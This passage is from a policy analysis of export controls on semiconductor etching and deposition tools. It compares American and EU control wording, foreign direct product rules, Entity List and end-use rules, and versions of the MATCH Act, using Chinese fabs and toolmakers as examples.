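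BIS says a country's parameters must "substantially align" with the American ones, but does not say how closely. A government that set the selectivity threshold for silicon germanium at 120:1 instead of 100:1 would control most of the same tools, yet might not qualify. If BIS published an acceptable range for each number, other governments would know how far they could adapt the text.

BIS included none of the deposition paragraphs in 3B001.d when it created the exception. Other countries can therefore word their deposition controls differently without losing this benefit, and some of the differences are large.

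### American and European texts compared

*Technical Proposals*, an annex on a Latvian government portal, contains draft additions to the EU list. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) repeats several of them almost word for word, including the entries on cryogenic wafer probers and process recipes. The draft is therefore a good guide to how the EU approaches etch and deposition tools, although the EU may have changed individual words before adopting 3B501.

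The table compares four of its paragraphs with the American text after December 2024.

| Tool | American text | European draft |
|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature epitaxy (growing crystalline silicon or silicon germanium) | Cleaning chamber, and deposition chamber designed for 685 °C or below | Cleaning chamber, and deposition chamber designed for below 685 °C |
| Isotropic dry etching | Silicon germanium-to-silicon selectivity of at least 100:1 | The same |
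| ALD of titanium aluminium carbide | Precursor vessel "designed and enabled" to operate above 30 °C | Precursor vessel "designed" to operate at 30 °C or above |
| Multistep metal contacts | Several chambers or stations, with no condition on transfer between steps | Several chambers, with high vacuum or an inert environment during transfer |

The numerical difference hardly matters for epitaxy, because it would affect only a chamber designed to run at exactly 685 °C and no lower. In December 2024, BIS removed its condition on the atmosphere inside the system. The European draft has no such condition, so the two texts would have differed more before then.

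The etch paragraphs match almost word for word, which suits the licence exception. The European draft even includes the same unclear note on the germanium content of test films. If BIS corrected that note alone, a tool might pass the selectivity test under only one of the two texts. BIS would do better to agree on the correction with the EU first.

For the ALD tool, the American wording includes the words "and enabled", and the European wording does not. A vessel that only software keeps below 30 °C therefore arguably escapes the American wording, but the European wording probably covers it because the vessel's design has not changed. However, the European draft also requires one metal source to be "functioning as" an aluminium source, and a maker that shipped the tool with that source disconnected could argue that it was not yet doing so.

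The paragraphs on metal contacts differ most. The American text covers a tool that performs all the listed steps and moves wafers between chambers at a pressure of 1 pascal, without inert gas. The European draft does not, because it uses the term "high vacuum", which engineers usually reserve for pressures below about 0.1 pascals. The draft gives no figure, so a tool that transfers wafers at 0.1 pascals may or may not be covered. A tool that performs every step at separate stations inside one chamber may also be outside the European paragraph, which refers to "multiple chambers". A separate European paragraph covers some single-chamber tools, but only for a particular tungsten process.

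The draft has no paragraphs to match the American controls on high-selectivity wet etching, through-silicon via etching or carbon hard masks.

The EU has since closed some gaps. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that an update in force from 20 November 2026 expanded 3B501 to include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers. BIS had extended its controls on ALD of those metals almost two years earlier. Between the two changes, an exporter in a member state without its own control might have been able to sell China a molybdenum deposition tool that would have needed an American licence.

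The European draft is clearer in places. In a paragraph on filling gaps between metal lines, it defines aspect ratio as depth to width, which would also settle the doubt about the ratio of 1:1.8 in 3B001.d.17. It defines "selective bottom-up" deposition of tungsten as preferential deposition on the bottom of a feature relative to the sidewall. This definition sets no minimum difference between the two rates, so a tool that deposits tungsten only 10 per cent faster on the bottom might qualify.

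Exporters can face different results even when the parameters are identical. AEB notes that items on the EU's common list always need authorisation for export from the EU, whereas the main American requirements for deposition tools apply only to Macau and Group D:5. National authorities in the EU decide on applications themselves, so a European licensing officer may approve a sale to China that BIS would refuse, even though both governments control the tool.

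### Tools made outside the United States

American toolmakers also manufacture abroad, so a drafter cannot assume that 3B001 covers every tool an American company sells. For example, Lam could sell an isotropic etch chamber to China from Malaysia but not from its American factories. The parameters described the chamber, but the American regulations did not apply to chambers made in Malaysia.

In its December 2024 rule, BIS extended that jurisdiction with two new foreign direct product rules, which apply American controls to foreign-made goods because of the American technology, software or equipment behind them. One covers tools that match the etch and deposition paragraphs of 3B001 and are going to Macau or a Group D:5 country. The other applies to transactions involving certain companies on the Entity List, and it also covers tools in 3B993 and 3B991.

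These rules can cover a foreign-made tool if it contains even one chip made with equipment derived from American technology. Almost every modern etcher has such a chip in its control electronics, so replacing American valves or power supplies with foreign ones usually does not take the tool outside the rules.

BIS exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not those from Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. Lam's chamber would now need an American licence if it shipped from Malaysia to China and met a paragraph of 3B001. A Korean company's tool would also need one, whether or not South Korea controlled it.

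For tools from the exempt countries, the local wording matters more than the American wording. The contact tool that moves wafers at 1 pascal shows the effect:

| Shipped to China from | Result |
|---|---|
| United States | Needs an American licence |
| South Korea | Needs an American licence under the foreign direct product rule |
| Germany | Outside the European draft's wording, and exempt from the American rule |

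Unless a national control or an end-use rule stopped the German sale, the Chinese fab could get the tool by choosing a German supplier. A drafter in Washington could prevent this by asking the EU to remove its vacuum condition, as BIS did. Making the American paragraph stricter would affect only the American and Korean companies.

The new rules also give drafters a reason to be precise. A Korean toolmaker with no American staff, and perhaps no past dealings with BIS, now has to decide whether its product is "selective" or "designed for" a listed process. It can count heating elements on a chuck as easily as an American company can, but it will find an undefined term harder to judge. If it guesses wrong, BIS may not find out until the tool is in China.

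### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Chinese toolmakers now advertise etching and deposition products in several of the controlled categories, which again raises the question of foreign availability. In September 2025 AMEC, a Chinese etch-tool maker, announced an etcher for very deep holes, ALD equipment for gate metals including titanium aluminium, and a reduced-pressure epitaxy system. It had already reported that Chinese production lines were using its etchers for holes with an aspect ratio of 60:1.

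If that last claim is right, the 30:1 limit in 3B993.c.1 no longer keeps Chinese fabs from etching deep holes. On the rough NAND figures used earlier, a 60:1 etcher could etch well over 64 layers in one pass, but not 128, which would need a ratio of about 71:1. Raising the limit to 70:1 would then decontrol the kind of tool China already makes and keep the control on more capable ones. But the 30:1 limit still has some value if the American etcher is faster or produces fewer defective holes than the Chinese one.

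The ALD announcement is harder to assess. Titanium aluminium films grown by ALD usually contain carbon from the precursor, so AMEC's tool may deposit much the same material that 3B001.d.8 controls. But a product launch cannot prove that the tool achieves a work function above 4.0 electronvolts, or that it does so consistently across thousands of wafers. The epitaxy system is also hard to assess, because "reduced pressure" describes neither the cleaning chamber nor the temperature on which 3B001.a.4 depends.

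The test that BIS applied in 2015 requires the Chinese product to be available in sufficient quantity and comparable in quality. The MATCH Act would apply a similar test. Lam's continued large sales to China suggest that Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace Lam for many steps, although the sales totals do not show which ones.

"Comparable quality" also depends on how well the parameter was chosen. In 2015 BIS asked whether Chinese etchers were comparable to those that 3B001.c described. If a paragraph specifies only aspect ratio, a slow Chinese machine that ruins one wafer in ten can match it, and toolmakers can argue that the control is pointless. Adding etch speed and evenness would make the comparison more demanding, but it would also give exporters more thresholds they could stay below to avoid the control.

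The best evidence would come from mature-node fabs in China, many of which can still buy American etchers without a licence. If these fabs regularly choose AMEC's machine for the same step at a similar price, that machine is probably good enough to weaken the control. If they pay more for the American one, the parameter may still be keeping something useful from the fabs that cannot buy it.

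## Adding other rules where parameters fall short

No parameter can separate the mature and advanced uses of some tools, such as the etcher that makes 64-layer NAND in one pass and 128-layer NAND in two. The drafter then has to base the control on who is buying the tool or what chips they make, or else control every tool of that type. BIS already controls tools by buyer and by chip, and some members of Congress want to control whole types.

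### A second tier of tools

The mildest option keeps the parameters but attaches a weaker licence requirement. A deposition tool in 3B001.d needs a licence for any customer in China. Entries 3B993 and 3B994, which cover equipment that mature fabs also use, have no licence requirement for China as a whole. McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that BIS controls these tools only when they are going to certain Chinese fabs.

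The licence requirement depends mainly on footnote 5, a mark that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts beside some names on its Entity List. In December 2024 BIS gave the mark to some newly listed companies and to others already on the list. An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell a 3B993 etcher to a marked fab, but doesn't need one to sell the same machine to an unlisted fab unless an end-use rule applies. The same is true of the ion implanters and measuring equipment in 3B994.

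With a second tier, the drafter no longer needs a number that separates old chips from new ones. The parameters only have to cover tools that would help an advanced fab. Covering mature-node machines as well does little harm, because most mature-node buyers still don't need a licence, but the exporter has to establish who the buyer is.

For American-made tools, though, the tier probably adds few buyers to those who need a licence. McGuire says the government already blocks all American tools, even basic ones, from advanced Chinese fabs, so a marked fab needs a licence for an ordinary 3B991 etcher too. Putting a tool in 3B993 mainly excludes it from the licence exception for older equipment and lets BIS see how many of these etchers go to unlisted fabs, because exporters report the ECCN when they ship. The tier fails if one of those fabs is making advanced chips that BIS doesn't know about.

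### What the fab makes

Section 744.23 of the American regulations bases the licence requirement on the chips that a facility makes. For a chip factory in Macau or a Group D:5 country, including China, the result depends on what the exporter knows:

| What the exporter knows about the facility | What needs a licence under section 744.23 |
|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Any item under American jurisdiction that the facility will use to develop or produce chips |
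| It makes chips, but the exporter doesn't know whether any are advanced | Chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the control list, including 3B991 etchers |
| It makes only older chips | Nothing |

A rule can require a licence based on what a facility makes, without defining the tool. If the facility makes advanced chips, even an etcher for its coarsest wiring needs a licence. The rule then depends on the definition of an advanced-node chip, which has its own thresholds, such as 128 layers for NAND.

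The exporter has to find out what happens in someone else's factory. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will become true, and officials can infer it from evidence that a company deliberately avoided the facts. Under the second row of the table, a toolmaker that cannot tell what a fab makes needs a licence, so exporters cannot benefit from ignorance there either.

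A laboratory can buy a memory chip, slice through it and count the layers, or look for the fins of a non-planar transistor. But this only works for products already on sale. To learn what a new fab will make, an exporter has to rely on the buyer's plans, the other tools it has ordered and what the buyer says.

McGuire's testimony shows how unreliable that can be. He lists new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly described as 28 nm projects, and says evidence suggests they are working well below 28 nm. He does not present the evidence, and a 22 nm process with flat transistors would be below 28 nm without counting as advanced. But if the sites are making 14 nm chips, an exporter who trusted the public description would have wrongly concluded that they were not advanced.

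A fab that changes its process after delivery is a harder problem. Suppose a fab buys ten etchers for 64-layer NAND and two years later uses them to make 128-layer chips in two stages. If the exporter had no reason to expect this, the sale was lawful. The change may still need a licence, because the regulations treat a new end use within the same country as a transfer. But the fab would have to apply for it, and BIS has little power over a Chinese company that already has the machines.

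BIS has more influence over what the fab needs next. Once an American supplier knows about the 128-layer chips, it needs a licence for each spare part, software key or additional tool it sends. Americans also face restrictions on servicing equipment there. But the fab may be able to turn to other suppliers. McGuire says companies from allied countries have largely been free to service tools at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

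The supplier also has a reason not to look too closely, because it would lose business if it learned about the new chips. A drafter could require toolmakers to ask buyers each year what they are producing, but the answers would be hard to check.

### Naming the fabs

Exporters would find it easier to check a list of names than to investigate each factory. In comments on the 2023 rules, they asked the government to identify the facilities that make advanced chips and the companies developing Chinese equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that this would help exporters comply and make the controls more effective. It published additions to the Entity List alongside its December 2024 rule. According to McGuire, the government has listed sixteen Chinese fabs because it determined that they were engaged in advanced production.

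A rule that names the buyer doesn't need to define the tool or the chip, but the exporter has to identify everyone involved in the sale, including any intermediary. To list a company, officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy.

This takes time, and companies can open new fabs in the meantime. In November 2025 McGuire reported several gaps:

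- CXMT, one of China's four largest chipmakers, was not on the list, although the other three were.
- Some Huawei-linked fabs were unlisted despite being across the street from listed ones.
- SMIC's Tianjin subsidiary and several others were on the list but had more permissive licensing policies than their parent companies, so they could still receive equipment.

BIS tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended the rule for a year. Even with such a rule, a listed company could own 40 per cent of a new fab and supply its engineers without the rule covering the fab.

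BIS named specific fabs, but its list does not give industry the certainty it presumably wanted. Exporters cannot treat an unlisted fab as approved, because BIS told them to continue their own checks and added eight warning signs to help them. BIS could also publish a list of fabs that it has confirmed make only mature-node chips. That would make ordinary sales easier, but BIS would have to inspect the fabs regularly, because any of them could change its process.

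Listed fabs may also switch to foreign suppliers. McGuire cites a congressional investigation of sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. The two suppliers' revenue from these companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 per cent. This is some evidence of switching, but it may overstate the problem for etching and deposition. ASML sells lithography machines, which Lam and Applied Materials do not make, so ASML's sales didn't necessarily replace theirs.

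### Controlling every tool that could help

McGuire's solution is to apply controls to all of China instead of distinguishing between fabs. He argues that country-wide controls are fairly easy to implement and leave far fewer opportunities to divert tools within China. One of his proposals would apply them to everything in 3B993 and 3B994. A broader one would cover all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, because advanced fabs use only that size.

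Wafer size is a much better parameter than most of those in 3B001. An exporter can check it from the chuck and the wafer-handling robot, without running a recipe. Makers could not easily avoid it, because an advanced fab cannot use a tool that takes only 200 mm wafers. The drafter would still have to deal with tools that accept either 200 mm or 300 mm wafers after a change of parts. The phrase "capable of" would probably cover those tools even when the maker ships them for 200 mm wafers.

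The control would reach far beyond advanced chips. McGuire says most fabs that can produce chips at 90 nm or below also use 300 mm tools, and the 90 nm process is more than twenty years old. He sees this broad reach as an advantage because he wants to slow the growth of China's share of mature-node production. He cites a projection that the share will rise from 34 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent by 2027.

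Under such a control, nobody has to prove what a fab makes. But the government has to justify refusing tools to factories that make chips for cars and washing machines, and persuade allied governments to do the same. If they don't, Chinese fabs can buy the tools from Japan or Europe.

### How the MATCH Act defines tools

The MATCH Act began with whole categories of equipment and later moved back towards parameters. The U.S. House bill introduced on 2 April 2026 named cryogenic etch equipment without giving a temperature. Physicists usually reserve "cryogenic" for temperatures below about −150 °C, but etch engineers also use it for milder cooling, such as to −60 °C. Without a definition, a toolmaker could have argued that a −60 °C etcher was not cryogenic.

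Baumgartner's April substitute and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June, changed the definitions considerably:

| | 2 April bill | April substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic etchers | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Etch and deposition tools in 3B993 | Covered unless officials exclude them | Not automatically covered | Not automatically covered |
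| Tools that already need a licence | All covered | Covered if they face a presumption of denial | No separate category |
| Standard for judging Chinese tools | The global market leader's product | The global market leader's product | Products sold by the United States and its allies |
| Licensing policy | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The cryogenic category in the first draft, since removed, would have stopped some sales that are now legal. None of the etch paragraphs in 3B001 or 3B993 depends on how cold the wafer is, and a cryogenic etcher that falls only under 3B993 can go to an unlisted mature fab without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls the removal somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept these tools from Chinese chipmakers, but that is true only of some buyers.

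The first draft may have covered much more than its sponsors intended. It included all equipment that needs a licence for any destination in a "country of concern", and those countries include Iran and Russia as well as China. Exporters need a licence to send even a 3B991 etcher to Russia. Read literally, the bill would have put these ordinary machines under country-wide controls for China too. The April substitute limited the clause to equipment facing a presumption of denial, but this hardly narrows it, because American policy is to refuse most exports to Russia. The June amendment leaves the clause out.

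The June text relies heavily on BIS's parameters, since its minimum list includes everything in 3B001 as that entry stood on 1 January 2026. If BIS later corrected the phrase "more than two metal precursors", the old wording would still define the minimum, although officials could add the missing tools separately. In 2024, BIS relaxed controls on seven items that mature fabs had adopted. Under the June text, it would find such a change difficult until the law expired after five years.

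Officials could still add tools that have no comparable Chinese rival, but the June text changed the standard of comparison. Suppose a Chinese etcher matches an American company's mid-range model but not the market leader's best machine. American etchers could still qualify for control under the April texts, but they might not under the June text, because officials could compare the Chinese machine with the mid-range model. The June text also requires officials to consider components, including electrostatic chucks and radio-frequency generators. This could cover parts that a fab might use to upgrade an ordinary etcher.

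The bill also has end-use and named-buyer rules. It would impose a presumption of denial on almost any item for a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, whatever the item's parameters. The same presumption would apply to restricted facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and to Chinese toolmakers. The bill would exempt existing plants that foreign companies own and operate in China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 36 to 8 for the revised bill in April. Baumgartner tried to add it to the annual defence bill with his June text, and Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported the House vote on that bill in July.

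On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The MATCH Act's prospects were still uncertain on 8 December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought it too broad and said Congress might not consider it until the following year.

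### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and ordinary chips

Toolmakers could lose a lot of revenue under a country-wide ban. McGuire says that the three leading American companies sold more than $20 billion of tools to China in 2024, and that every major equipment maker gets about 40 per cent of its revenue there. These figures are an upper limit on the direct loss, since they include sales that a narrower ban would still allow. But they explain why companies objected to categories that included mature-node tools.

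Whether the lost sales would hold China back depends on what its fabs could buy instead. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* is more sceptical about etching and deposition, describing Chinese tools in these fields as at or near the level advanced production requires, though perhaps slower and not yet available in large enough numbers.

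McGuire claims that American and allied companies hold the entire market for advanced etch and deposition tools. That is hard to reconcile with AMEC's report that Chinese production lines use its etchers for 60:1 holes. He also says a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably reach no better than 90 nm. This could be true even if Chinese etchers are good, because a fab is limited by its weakest essential tool, and ChinaTalk identifies lithography as the field where China has no adequate replacement. A country-wide ban on etchers would therefore probably cost American companies more sales for each month of delay than a ban on lithography machines.

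The MATCH Act's supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that the bill would restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers, which would make it harder for AMEC to replace the banned machines. McGuire says these companies still buy components from allied countries, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers, so the restriction would need Japan's cooperation.

Critics can also argue that controls might disrupt the supply of ordinary chips. According to McGuire, China had almost 60 per cent of the mature-node fabs that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025. If these fabs could not expand or replace worn-out tools, carmakers and other customers might face shortages until factories elsewhere caught up. McGuire worries more about long-term dependence on China. Both concerns are reasonable, but dependence is a matter of market power, and a drafter who wants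 to reduce it should state that aim instead of describing the control as a limit on advanced chips.

### One etcher under all four rules

The table's example is an American etcher that makes holes 80 nm wide and 3.2 micrometres deep in insulating material on 300 mm wafers. It has pulsed power, 250-millisecond valves and a 16-zone chuck. The machine falls under 3B993.c.1 because the holes have an aspect ratio of 40:1, but not under 3B001.c.1.c, because its chuck has too few zones. The table shows when each rule alone would require a licence for a sale to China. The last column assumes that BIS adopts McGuire's 300 mm proposal.

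| Buyer | 3B993 tier | Section 744.23 | Entity List | All 300 mm tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab with footnote 5 that makes 128-layer NAND | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlisted fab that the exporter knows makes 128-layer NAND | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unlisted fab whose products the exporter cannot determine | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unlisted fab that the exporter knows makes only 64-layer NAND | No | No | No | Yes |

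The second tier and the Entity List give the same results because both depend on BIS having named the buyer. Section 744.23 also covers the two unlisted fabs that make, or might be making, advanced chips. It allows the sale to the 64-layer fab, which is the right result on the day of shipment but may not be two years later.

Only the 300 mm control would stop that sale. But if AMEC's etcher is as good as the company reports, the fab could buy one and switch to 128 layers anyway. The June version of the MATCH Act might not cover the American machine, because officials could find that AMEC already makes a comparable one in high volume.

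For this etcher, a better rule might require a licence for all of China but exempt fabs that report their layer counts to the toolmaker and accept a machine that stops working without a new software key each year. If the 64-layer fab moved to 128 layers, it would lose the exemption, and the toolmaker would need a licence to send the next key. The fab might lie about its products or bypass the software lock, but it would no longer have a permanent key that let it keep using the etcher after changing its process.
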